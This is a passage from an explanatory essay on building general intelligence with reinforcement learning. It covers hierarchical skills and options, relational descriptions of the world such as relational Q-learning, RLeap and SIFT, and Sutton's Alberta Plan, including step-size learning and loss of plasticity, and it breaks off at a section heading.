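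Google's SayCan, a robot system from 2022, combined this knowledge with RL. The robot had a fixed list of skills. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a value function trained with RL estimated the skill's chance of success from the robot's current state. The robot multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product. For example, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, their chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Much like an option's start set, the value function indicates where a skill can be used. The language model supplied the order of the steps, but people had chosen the skills.

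Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, also made its own skills. GPT-4 wrote a short program for a task such as making a pickaxe, ran it, corrected it after errors and stored it in a library if it worked. Later programs could call the stored ones. Each program resembles an option, with the code as its policy, and ends when the code finishes. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents. Its developers never trained GPT-4 on reward, which counts against the idea that only RL can produce reusable skills. But Voyager received text descriptions of the game and could use ready-made commands for movement and mining, so it avoided most of the low-level control that RL agents had to learn.

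A call to a tool such as a search engine or a compiler is also like an option, since the agent makes one decision and waits for the result. Sub-agents extend the idea to skills that can themselves plan. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead model divides a question among several sub-agents that search the web at the same time. On an internal test, the system did 90% better than the lead model working alone. But Anthropic reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as an ordinary chat, and that on a separate browsing test token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from searching more, as it did for Nachum's robots, rather than from the hierarchy itself.

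Developers have since trained delegation with RL, and some of the old problems have returned. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it reported training the lead model to direct sub-agents while keeping the sub-agents fixed, so the lead model did not have to learn about sub-agents that kept changing. But the lead model tended to do all the work itself, much like an option that takes over the whole task, so Moonshot gave it an extra reward early in training for using sub-agents in parallel. The finished system completed some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

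These systems supply a large part of the missing hierarchy. They can divide up unfamiliar tasks, use skills that other people wrote and explain their plans in words. But unlike options, a written plan has no estimate of the return from each step and no learned rule for when to give up on one, so the model has to judge both as it goes. Temporal credit assignment also remains a problem if developers reward only the final result.

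### Skills inside a sequence model

A model trained to predict one step at a time may also form multi-step skills internally. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, using small models trained from scratch. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured locations in a particular order, either by moving through a grid world or by controlling each joint of a simulated four-legged robot. The models learned to predict the experts' next actions from these recordings, which contained no rewards and did not identify the location an expert was heading for.

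The researchers could nevertheless read the current destination from the grid-world model's internal activity. They could also steer both kinds of model by training a small controller for each destination, which altered the activity in a middle layer. The model then produced all the movements needed to get there. By switching the controllers on in the right order, they got the models to complete routes that were longer than any in the training data and visited the destinations in new orders.

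People still had to say which controller to use and when. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained another network, the metacontroller, to produce the controllers by itself. At each step it combines a new instruction with the old one:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the current instruction, z̃ₜ is a proposed new one, and βₜ is a number between 0 and 1. When βₜ is near 0, the old instruction continues, and when it is near 1, the new one replaces it, so βₜ works like an option's ending condition. During this training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including the expert's later actions. It learned to switch instructions almost exactly when the expert changed destination, although nobody had marked those moments.

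The last stage used RL, and the agent received its only reward for visiting every location in the right order. A pretrained model that varied its actions one at a time had about a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, so a standard RL method for language models almost never had a success to learn from. In what Kobayashi and colleagues call "internal RL", the agent instead chose instructions for the metacontroller and made a new choice only when the metacontroller switched. It learned to complete most of the routes. The standard method, an earlier hierarchical method and two altered versions of the system were all still failing after a million episodes.

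In one of these failures, the researchers made a version of the metacontroller choose a new instruction at every step. It found the reward fairly often at the start but did not learn effectively from its successes. In this experiment, longer actions therefore helped with credit assignment as well as exploration. Nachum's tasks may not have shown the benefit for credit assignment because the robots could get it by adding up rewards over three steps, which would be of little use when the only reward comes at the end of a long route.

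The other altered version trained the metacontroller and the prediction model together. In most settings, it switched once at the start and then kept the same instruction to the end, so one "skill" covered the whole route. The skills emerged only when the researchers trained the prediction model first and then froze it. Freezing the lower level also kept it from changing while the upper level learned, as in h-DQN and Kimi K2.5.

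In this experiment, the skills came from prediction, and the agent learned from reward how to combine them. RL was essential because finding the new routes required a search for reward, but RL from scratch would have had practically no chance of succeeding. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their setting was highly controlled. They built every task from a small set of destinations that the experts had already visited, so the agent had to recombine known skills but not invent new ones. They suggest applying the method to reasoning in large language models, where nobody can list the correct skills in advance to check whether the metacontroller has found them.

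## Describing the world by objects and relations

The agents that Kobayashi and colleagues trained could recombine their skills because every task used the same few destinations. A household robot would have to use its skills on cups and doors it has never encountered. Whether it can depends on how it describes them. The remaining part of the four-part claim is that it should describe them as objects with relations between them.

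### Three descriptions of the same blocks

Researchers often compare descriptions in the blocks world, a toy problem in which an agent moves one block at a time onto the table or onto another block. Three labelled blocks have 13 possible arrangements: 6 with all three in one tower, 6 with two stacked and the third on the table, and 1 with all three directly on the table.

The crudest description of a world gives each configuration of objects a number. *Learning in Worlds with Objects* (Kaelbling, Oates and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of an action that turns configuration 5434 into configuration 10334. The numbers don't indicate which configurations are similar, so an agent can't apply what it learns about one configuration to the others.

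A list of features is better. Each feature is a yes-or-no fact, such as "block 10 is green" or "block 3 is on block 5". The agent can now learn that it earns a reward whenever all the blocks are green, however they are stacked. But "block 3 is on block 5" and "block 4 is on block 5" are still unrelated entries in the list. If someone adds an eleventh block to a set of ten, the agent gets 21 new features for the blocks' positions and has learned nothing about any of them.

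A relational description keeps the objects separate from the relation, as in on(block3, block5). The agent can then use rules that apply to any object, such as "to clear A, keep moving whatever is on top of its stack to the table until nothing is on A". If C is on B and B is on A, the agent moves C and then B.

| Blocks | Numbered states | Yes-or-no features for position | Rules for clearing A |
|---|---|---|---|
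| 3 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 501 | 25 | 1 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 100 | 1 |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 400 | 1 |

Poole and Mackworth give a larger example in *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents*. One relation between pairs of 100 individuals corresponds to 10,000 features and 2^10,000 states. They add that a programmer can write a relational rule before knowing which individuals exist. For instance, a rule about which grades pass a course also covers students who have not yet enrolled.

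Some tasks have no such short rule. Finding the shortest way to turn one arrangement of blocks into another is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a simple rule, putting every misplaced block on the table and then rebuilding, takes at most twice as many moves as necessary.

In a 2006 paper for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, Poole and Mackworth took a position similar to the four-part claim. They argued that a really intelligent agent has to learn, work at several levels of detail, and reason about objects and relations at the same time. Researchers had made progress by simplifying some of these. Logical AI had objects and relations but traditionally avoided probabilities, while RL handled chance but began with numbered states and later moved to features. Poole and Mackworth called the extension of RL to individuals and relations an open research problem.

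### The agenda of 2001

Kaelbling and colleagues had set out a plan for that extension five years earlier. They wrote that it was "almost embarrassing" to be working on blocks again, but they made the problem harder than the traditional version. The agent's view is noisy and incomplete, and taller towers are more likely to fall unless other towers support them. The agent might earn its reward for putting a red block on every green one, for copying the leftmost stack, or for building a high tower and knocking it over to make a loud crash. The researchers wanted the agent to learn a strategy that works from any starting arrangement. They then wanted to see whether learning one task speeds up learning the next.

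They used objects mainly because people seem to think in terms of them. They also pointed out that an agent has to act as if it knows rules such as "if A is on B, moving B will probably move A too", which nobody can state compactly without objects. This is a good argument that objects make such rules compact, but it doesn't show whether the agent needs an explicit list of objects or only has to behave as if it had one.

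Kaelbling and colleagues planned to combine the language of logic with methods for learning under uncertainty. Pure logic works badly in real environments because observations contradict one another. A full probability model has to cover too many outcomes. A falling tower, for example, can land in an enormous number of ways. The group suggested that the agent should predict only the few most likely outcomes of an action and simply react if something else happens. They also wanted the agent's goals to determine which parts of the world it models, because a complete model would be too large.

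As a compromise, they proposed starting with deictic descriptions, which identify an object by its relation to the agent, such as "the block I am holding". A rule about the held block covers every block the agent might pick up, and ordinary learning methods can use such descriptions as features. The agent can see only what it is attending to, so it also needs actions that move its attention and some memory of what it has seen.

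*Relational Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2002 review by van Otterlo, describes experiments by Kaelbling's group in which this compromise failed. The agents had to pick up a green block. With neural networks, agents that used a full list of features earned more reward than the deictic agents. With decision trees, the deictic agents did better, but neither kind matched the neural networks unless the trees grew very large. The group attributed the difficulty to exploration, because an agent that controls its own attention can spend a long time looking at things that don't matter. They titled one of their papers "The thing that we tried didn't work very well" and concluded that a move to fully relational descriptions was almost inevitable.

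Van Otterlo supports that conclusion with an argument about how most learning programs generalise. They treat situations as similar if their features have similar values. In tic-tac-toe, the outcome depends on how the marks relate to one another, and two boards that differ in a single square may have opposite outcomes. A designer can always convert relations into features, but has to fix the number of objects, put them in some order and include every possible relation between them.

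### Learning a logical tree from reward

In 2001 Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens published the best-known early method, relational Q-learning. It keeps the usual rule for learning the value of an action but stores the values in a decision tree whose questions can contain variables. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent plays an episode and chooses its actions with the help of the current tree.
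2. It calculates a value for each action it took, using the reward and its estimate for the next situation.
3. It stores each action as an example, together with the facts that were true at the time, the goal and the value.
4. A second program builds a new tree from all the examples. It picks the questions that best separate high values from low ones.

Van Otterlo gives a possible tree for tic-tac-toe. It first tests whether placing X on a square would win the game, and if so gives that move a value of 10. Otherwise, it tests whether O would win by taking the same square, and if so gives the blocking move a value of 6. Every other move is worth 3. The tree doesn't refer to any particular square, so these two tests cover the whole board.

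Values cause a problem when the number of objects grows. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for the move that clears A, with γ = 0.9. If one block is on A, the best move is worth 1. With four blocks above A, it is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and with nine it is worth about 0.43. An agent that has practised with only five blocks has never needed a value for a stack with nine blocks above A. Džeroski and colleagues therefore had the agent learn a second tree, which records only whether a move is optimal. Moving the top block off A's stack is optimal however high the stack is.

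In the blocks world, the method learned from small problems and transferred what it learned to harder ones. It could also generalize across goals, because the tree uses variables for the blocks in the goal. An agent that has learned to put A on B doesn't have to start again when the goal is to put C on D. This was an improvement over numbered states, where adding a block created a new problem.

Learning the trees was slow, however, because the original program kept every example and built a new tree after each episode. A faster version extended one tree gradually, but it could not undo a bad question near the top. Driessens and Hendrik Blockeel applied the method to Digger, a computer game about collecting gold and avoiding monsters. The whole game was too difficult to learn at once, so they first trained the agent on gold and monsters separately and then let it use both trees to learn the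 full game.

The designers also had to supply the objects and relations. The tree-building program receives each situation as a list of facts and chooses its tests from a fixed vocabulary. It cannot find blocks in an image or work out that "on" is a useful relation. The choice of vocabulary can determine whether the agent generalises. If the only relation is "on", a tree identifies the blocks in A's stack by testing whether a block is on A, then whether it is on a block that is on A, and so on. A tree learned from stacks of five does not have enough tests for a stack of ten. If the designer also supplies the relation "above", one test is enough for a stack of any height, but the designer has then built part of the solution into the vocabulary.

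### Why a general agent might have to build its own descriptions

In *On the necessity of abstraction*, Konidaris (2019) makes a similar point about AlphaZero. It learned chess in about four hours by playing against itself, but its designers gave it the board as an 8-by-8 array and a list of legal moves, which contain exactly what matters in chess. A general-purpose robot would start with camera images and motors. It would have to recognise the same position from different angles, with different chess sets and in different light, and treat "move the pawn to e4" as one action whatever kind of gripper it has.

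Konidaris concludes that general intelligence requires the ability to build an abstract description for each new problem. Nobody could build in every description in advance, since the same robot might have to book a flight or compose a sonnet. People can build such a description for chess, although nothing like chess appears in their evolutionary history. Konidaris uses RL to divide the task of building a description into two parts, because the agent needs both a compact set of states and a compact set of actions.

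The argument is convincing about abstraction in general, but it doesn't establish that the descriptions must be relational or readable by people. Konidaris accepts that deep networks probably owe part of their success to learning abstract states in their layers. An agent like DQN learns these states for one game at a time, so the unsolved problem is forming a suitable description quickly when the task changes.

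### How skills determine symbols

Konidaris's research also connects layered action with relational descriptions. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez asked what an agent needs to know to plan with a set of options it already has, each with its start set and ending condition.

Suppose a robot can walk to a cupboard and open it. To check whether it can carry out these skills in that order, it has to know where walking will leave it and from which states it can start opening the door. If Z(s) is the probability that the robot is in state s after walking, then

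probability that it can open the cupboard = Σ Z(s), over every state s from which opening can start

If walking leaves the robot within reach of the door 95% of the time, and nothing else prevents it from opening the door, the probability that it can carry out the plan is 0.95. The cupboard's colour doesn't affect this probability, so the robot can ignore it. But if the robot couldn't tell states within reach from states out of reach, it couldn't judge the plan. It therefore needs only the symbols that represent the preconditions and effects of its skills. Konidaris says the resulting description is provably necessary and sufficient for calculating whether a sequence of skills can run and how much reward it would bring.

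The team tested this on a mobile robot, which learned its symbols from its own sensors. For opening a cupboard, one symbol meant that the robot was in front of the cupboard, and another meant that its arms were stowed, so it was carrying nothing. Opening the cupboard switched off the symbol for "closed" and switched on the symbol for "open". The robot learned each symbol as a probability distribution over its map position, its joint positions or its depth sensor readings. A planning program could then use the symbols without processing the sensor data.

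This result gives layered action a new role. An agent that starts with skills gets symbols that all relate to something it can do, while one that starts by grouping states can easily create groups that no available skill can move it between. But the skills also limit the symbols, so a robot that can only push things will have no symbol for objects that fit in its hand.

The cupboard symbols also applied to only one cupboard, so they were closer to features than to relations. In 2022 Steven James, Benjamin Rosman and Konidaris extended the method to objects. Their agent learned object types from Minecraft images and reused what it knew about a type in new tasks. It still started with its skills already in place.

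### Attention as a way to learn relations

Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind tried in 2018 to get relations from reward without a designed vocabulary. Their agent used attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer networks in today's language models. The network first turns the image into a grid of cells. For each cell, it computes a list of numbers q that works as a search request and another list k that works as a label. The weight that cell i gives to cell j is

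wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum covers all cells. If there were only two cells, and the terms in the exponents were 4 and 0, the weights would be about 0.98 and 0.02. The network then mixes information from the cells according to these weights. It uses the same calculation for every pair, so whatever it learns about one pair can apply to another pair elsewhere in the image.

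They tested the agent on Box-World, a grid in which coloured keys open boxes with locks of the same colour. Each box contains another key, and the last one contains a gem. Opening the wrong box can use up a key and make the level impossible to solve. On levels that required longer chains of boxes than any in training, the agent with attention solved more than 88%. A comparable agent without attention solved 5% of levels with six boxes and none with eight or ten. On levels with combinations of keys and locks that neither agent had trained on, the agent with attention solved 97% and the other solved 13%. The attention weights often linked keys to the locks they could open, although nobody had defined an "opens" relation.

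This is good evidence that reward can teach a network to use relations when the network's structure makes it easy to compare objects. But every key and lock in Box-World fills one coloured square, so the objects are almost as easy to find as if someone had listed them.

Results were less encouraging when tasks came as instructions. BabyAI, a test environment published by Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues in 2019, gives an agent commands such as "put the red ball next to the box". Each command combines a few familiar words, so an agent that understood the words should need few examples of the full command. The agents, which learned from scratch by imitation or RL, needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations for tasks that people find trivial. In *From Data-based to Model-based AI*, Geffner (2019) cites the BabyAI team's conclusion that such methods "scale and generalize poorly" on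 tasks built from parts.

### RLeap

Hector Geffner, who works on automated planning at RWTH Aachen University, used this finding to argue for a different approach in the proposal for RLeap, a project funded by the European Research Council. In his view, planning researchers already know what a good relational language looks like, so the program should search directly for a description in that language. He doesn't expect relations to emerge from attention or a clever loss function. The project's aim was to learn such descriptions from raw images, without symbols supplied in advance.

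The proposal separates finding the relations from recognising them. It starts with a map in which every situation is a point with a picture attached, and every action is an arrow from one point to another. A program first ignores the pictures and searches for the simplest set of objects, relations and actions that would produce a map of the same shape. This gives each point a list of facts, which can serve as labels for training a vision system. The relations don't depend on how the blocks look, because the program found them without the pictures.

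RLeap ran from October 2020 to March 2026. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the European Commission's site for research results, by the end of 2022 the team had learned descriptions from the structure of such maps and from images already divided into objects, and was just starting on raw images. The team said it would consider its goals accomplished if it could do the same for Atari-like video games and a robot arm. The report also gives the team's view that deep RL handles images and continuous movement well but, by itself, produces representations that people can't understand or reuse. RWTH Aachen's undated page *Our Research* still lists learning symbols from raw images as an open challenge.

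The most impressive results concern finding relations from actions. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) introduced SIFT, a program whose only input is sequences of actions, such as pick(a), drop(a), pick(b), with no description of the situations themselves. SIFT tests hypotheses about which actions change a hidden fact about a block. Suppose the hypothesis is that only "pick" changes the fact. In the sequence pick(a), drop(a), pick(a), the first "pick" would make the fact true and the second would make it true again, although nothing had made it false. SIFT assumes that an action never makes a fact true when it is already true, so it rejects the hypothesis. If "drop" makes the fact false, the sequence is consistent, and SIFT has found the relation that people call "holding".

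SIFT's actions had to name every object involved, even those an agent would have no reason to mention. An action that unstacked a block, for example, also had to name the block underneath. The group's *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) allowed some of these names to be missing but required the situations as input. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner combined the two methods in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (2026). In the blocks world, their program first discovers "holding", which identifies the block the agent is putting down in each "stack" action. The program uses this information to discover "on", and then uses "on" to work out which block was underneath in each "unstack" action.

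They tested the method that uses no view of the situations on 14 planning problems, giving it an average of only 55% of the object names. The learned rules correctly classified every test sequence as possible or impossible, including sequences from versions of the problems with different objects. Learning took seconds for most problems but about 31 hours for one about drivers and deliveries.

Relational Q-learning needed people to supply both the objects and the relations, while this method needs them to supply only some of the objects. It still requires sequences without errors and actions that always have the same effect. It also needs extra information when the actions name no objects. For a sliding-tile puzzle with only the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", the data must also show where the blank is and which tiles are next to it.

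The project also returned to RL in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025), which used a variant of DQN with a graph neural network that passes information between objects appearing in the same fact. The agent would almost never have reached a difficult goal by chance, so the program relabelled its failures. If the goal was a tower of four particular blocks and the agent had stacked two of them, the program stored the episode as a success at stacking those two. In another version, the program also gave credit for a similar tower made of the wrong blocks. A third version treated the complete final arrangement as the goal.

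The agents trained on problems with 2 to 14 blocks and were then tested on problems with 20 to 50. For each of four kinds of problem, the table shows how many out of 100 were solved by the agents and by LAMA, a standard planning program that does no training beforehand.

| Problem | Credit for part of the goal | Credit for a similar pattern | Credit for the final arrangement | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
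| Blocks | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 100 | 100 | 74 | 0 |
| Delivering several packages to one place | 11 | 12 | 0 | 99 |
| Planning a hike for couples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Share solved across all 15 test sets | 82% | 79% | 51% | 81% |

On the blocks problems, the second version needed an average of 97 moves, compared with 233 for LAMA's first solutions, so the agent was not just wandering until it reached the goal. The same policy worked on problems with vastly more possible arrangements than those it had practised on, which is some of the clearest evidence for combining RL with relational descriptions. Relabelling also created a natural curriculum, because the agent achieved larger parts of the goal as it improved.

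The failures came from exploration and relabelling. Random actions occasionally delivered one package but almost never several to the same place, so the agent usually learned to deliver just one. In the spanner problem, relabelling counted a run that reached a dead end as a success if the agent had tightened some of the nuts, so the agent learned nothing from it about avoiding dead ends. The perfect scores on that problem came from choosing the best of ten trained models. People had to supply the relations, so Ståhlberg and Geffner showed what RL can do when it is given a good relational description. Gösgens and colleagues showed how a program might find such a description without reward.

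### Whether language models now supply the relations

Language models might make this work unnecessary, because words such as "on", "inside" and "holding" already name the relations that matter to people. A model that learns to predict text also has to keep track of what is related to what. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied how nine language models link the things mentioned in a sentence, such as Ann and pie in "Ann loves pie". The models combined three ways of finding Ann: by her position in the text, by her link to pie, and by a more direct internal pointer. Position became unreliable in the middle of long lists, and the other two mechanisms partly made up for it. Nobody designed these mechanisms, so prediction alone can evidently teach a transformer some relational structure. This structure is less tidy than a list of facts, because its reliability depends partly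 on where an item appears.

Another test is whether a model can reason about relations when the words give no clues. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati replaced the terms in blocks-world problems with unrelated ones, such as "craves" for "on". The problems kept the same structure, so a program like LAMA would solve both versions equally well. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones. Ordinary language models had solved fewer than 5% of the disguised problems. OpenAI had trained o1 with RL to reason at length, so reward may have helped it use relations it could not recognise from the words.

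The gap has since narrowed. In November 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA. Disguising the words still reduced its score, but by less than in the earlier tests. People also find logic puzzles harder when the content is unfamiliar, so some dependence on familiar words doesn't show that a model lacks relational reasoning. The problems came with their objects and relations already written out, so the tests measure how well a model uses a relational description, but not whether it can produce one from camera images.

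*ViPlan*, a 2025 benchmark by Matteo Merler and colleagues, tests that step. In one method, a model that accepts images answers questions such as "is the red block on the blue block?" and a planning program uses the answers. In the other, the model looks at the image and chooses actions directly. Using explicit relations worked better in a visual blocks world, where one wrong fact can ruin a plan, while choosing actions directly worked better in a simulated household, where common sense and recovering from mistakes mattered more. Merler and colleagues concluded that the models still struggled with visual reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but the household result suggests that a list of relations can be a handicap if some entries are wrong or missing.

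*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), which Kaelbling wrote with Ashay Athalye, Nishanth Kumar and others, describes the system closest to the 2001 agenda. The robot was given a set of basic skills and a handful of short demonstrations. A pretrained model proposed many relations that might matter and judged from camera images which were true. A learning program then kept a small set that helped predict what the skills would do. With these relations, the robot could plan for new goals that involved more objects and longer sequences of actions than the demonstrations. The candidate relations came from pretraining, and the skills determined which were worth keeping, much as Konidaris's result would suggest. The robot therefore got its vocabulary without learning it from reward, and without its designers writing it by hand as Džeroski and colleagues had to.

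## Learning continually from experience: the Alberta Plan and Oak

Kaelbling's group let a pretrained model propose the relations their robot would use. Richard Sutton wants an agent to create such concepts from its own experience and keep revising them for as long as it runs. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, and his research programme is the fullest current attempt to build general intelligence on RL. The design has layered perception and action, but the agent has to find the features and skills itself while it pursues reward. The design doesn't build in objects and relations either, so the agent would also have to discover those if they proved useful.

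### Why Sutton wants agents to learn during use

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first. These programs were later overtaken by general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning. In computer vision, for example, networks that learned their own image processing did better than programs with hand-designed edge detectors. In a lecture covered by The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton said that building in knowledge satisfies the researcher but eventually holds back progress.

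In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that people attached to existing knowledge have tended to neglect learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay in 2019 that successful vision networks also contain human knowledge, because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. The history is therefore better evidence against detailed hand-written rules than against all built-in structure. Sutton's own design has a good deal of built-in structure, including options and planning.

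Sutton's case for learning during use also depends on what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because the world contains other agents. Two equally complex agents can't each hold a complete model of the other. Every agent therefore has to approximate, and an approximation that works well in one part of the world may work badly in another.

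An example shows why this favours continual learning, even if the world never changes. Suppose a robot can store only one number as its prediction of the temperature in a building that is always 15 degrees on the north side and 25 on the south. The best fixed prediction is 20, which is always wrong by 5. A robot that moves its prediction halfway towards each new reading is wrong by up to 10 when it changes sides, but by less than 1 after four readings. If it usually stays on one side for a long time, it does much better than the fixed prediction. In 2007 Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver found a similar effect in computer Go, where a program that kept adjusting its weights to the current position played better than one that had settled on fixed weights.

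But a robot that could store two predictions and recognise which side it was on wouldn't need to keep learning. The premise implies that any fixed system will be imperfect in a big world, but not that changing its weights is always a better remedy than giving it more memory.

Sutton and Javed use the same premise to argue against training on data from simulators. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Someone would have to understand the problem well enough to generate the right training data for the drone. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator, and that an agent could do this itself if it learned its own world model. Huang's example shows that a simulator can be useful without reproducing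 the whole world. Javed's reply is mainly about the work required, since each new task may need another team of engineers.

### The twelve steps

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a programme for the following five to ten years. Its agent learns only from its observations, actions and rewards, with no separate training phase. If the agent learns, plans or creates new concepts at all, it does so throughout its life. The plan calls this "temporal uniformity" and uses it as a constraint to narrow the choice of designs, allowing exceptions where necessary.

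The basic agent has four components: perception, which summarises past experience as a state; policies; value functions; and a world model, which can also predict the results of options. The agent may learn all four, and some of the policies and value functions may be for signals other than reward. The first three components run at every time step so that the agent can react quickly, while planning with the model continues in the background. The agent can act cautiously until planning finds something better.

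The plan's twelve steps begin with hard problems in their simplest form and end with complete agents:

| Step | Problem to solve |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep learning from examples with a fixed set of features, and set the step sizes automatically |
| 2 | Create new features and discard the least useful |
| 3 | Do the same for predictions about a continuing stream of experience |
| 4 | Do the same for choosing actions |
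| 5 | Make predictions in terms of average reward per step |
| 6 | Assemble test problems that never end, and learn to control them |
| 7 | Plan for the highest average reward |
| 8 | Build a first prototype that combines these abilities with a one-step world model |
| 9 | Decide which states planning should consider, and how to explore |
| 10 | Build a second prototype that adds subtasks and options |
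| 11 | Build Oak, which also evaluates and replaces its own features, subtasks, options and models |
| 12 | Use such an agent to increase the intelligence of a person or another agent |

Steps 5 to 7 of the Alberta Plan use average reward because an agent that never stops has no final total to maximise. Sutton and colleagues expected researchers to work on several steps at once, since nobody can know exactly which parts a complete system needs until someone builds one.

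The individual methods have advanced further than the prototypes. In 2024, Javed, Arsalan Sharifnassab and Sutton published SwiftTD for Step 3, a form of temporal-difference learning with learned step sizes, and tested it on predictions about Atari games. Three other Alberta researchers, Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood, made progress on Step 4 the same year. Their deep RL agents discarded each moment of experience after using it once, but learned about as efficiently as agents with a replay memory like DQN's. For Steps 5 and 7, Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Sutton published methods for learning and planning with average reward in 2021. They proved that these methods reach the right answer when the agent can list every state, which a robot with a camera can't do.

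### A separate step size for every weight

Step 1 addresses how much a system should change after each error, which is called the step size. If the step size is too large, noise and unusual examples overwrite what the system knows, and if it is too small, the system learns slowly. In most methods, an expert chooses one overall step size to start from, but Sutton wants the system to learn a separate one for each weight.

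His 1992 algorithm, IDBD, does this for a system that predicts a number by multiplying each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results. As set out in *Learning to Forget* (2026), which adds weight decay to the method, each update includes these calculations:

δ = correct value − predicted value

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδxᵢhᵢ

αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

Here αᵢ is the weight's own step size, θ controls how fast step sizes change, and hᵢ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. If the new error would move the weight in the same direction as those changes, the previous steps were probably too small, so αᵢ grows. If it would move the weight in the opposite direction, they were probably too large, so αᵢ shrinks.

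If αᵢ is 0.1, θ is 0.1, the error is 2, the input is 1 and hᵢ is 0.5, then βᵢ rises by 0.1 and the step size grows to about 0.11. With hᵢ at −0.5, the step size would shrink to about 0.09. Noise pushes a weight back and forth, so inputs that predict nothing tend to end up with small step sizes. The algorithm tests the weights on each new example before using that example to change them, which Sutton calls online cross-validation.

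*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with Adam and RMSProp, two widely used methods that adjust step sizes according to the typical size of recent corrections. Neither method checks whether its adjustments reduce the error. On simple problems, IDBD consistently improved its step sizes, but the other two did not. Sutton argues that learned step sizes would also help cure catastrophic forgetting, because most weights would hardly move when a new example arrived. This is plausible, but results on simple problems don't show whether it would work in a very large network.

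### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training can also lose the ability to learn new things, even when it doesn't have to remember the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and four colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in August 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks using 1,000 classes of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network trained on 600 images from each of two classes, such as crocodiles and guitars, and then had to tell the two classes apart. The same network then continued training on a new pair.

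In results the team first reported in 2023, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A network without hidden layers does about as well, so the deep network had lost nearly all the benefit of its depth. Forgetting can't explain the decline because each test covered only the current pair.

Another experiment trained a network on five classes of images, then added five more at a time, up to 100. The network kept access to all the earlier images, but its earlier training left it about 5 percentage points less accurate at the end than a network trained from scratch on the same 100 classes.

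The group also trained a simulated four-legged robot with a standard RL method. They changed the friction under its feet every 2 million steps, and the robot became progressively worse at adapting. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. An RL agent's experience changes whenever its behaviour does, so its learning problem can change even when its environment stays the same.

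Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the damaged networks had stopped responding to any input, that the weights had grown large, and that the remaining units had become less varied. Ordinary training starts with random weights, which give the network many different features to build on, but never renews that variety.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. It regularly replaces a few of the least useful units, estimating a unit's usefulness roughly as

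usefulness = average size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A unit with an average output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The replacement unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't change the network's output at first. The algorithm also protects new units from replacement for a while to give them time to become useful. With 100 units and a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000, it replaces one unit every 100 updates.

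Continual backpropagation kept the network learning well through 5,000 of the two-class tasks. Combined with a penalty on large weights, it also largely prevented the robot's decline. Simpler methods also helped, including that penalty alone and small random changes to all the weights. Adam and dropout, both common in deep learning, often made the problem worse.

These experiments are strong evidence that ordinary training methods can fail in a long-lived agent. They are weaker evidence that Sutton's group has solved continual learning, because the two-class tasks did not test whether the network remembered earlier pairs. Replacing units could even increase forgetting. A unit that recognises Christmas decorations might seem useless by July and be replaced, and the network would have to learn the feature again in December.

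### One feature through Oak's five moves

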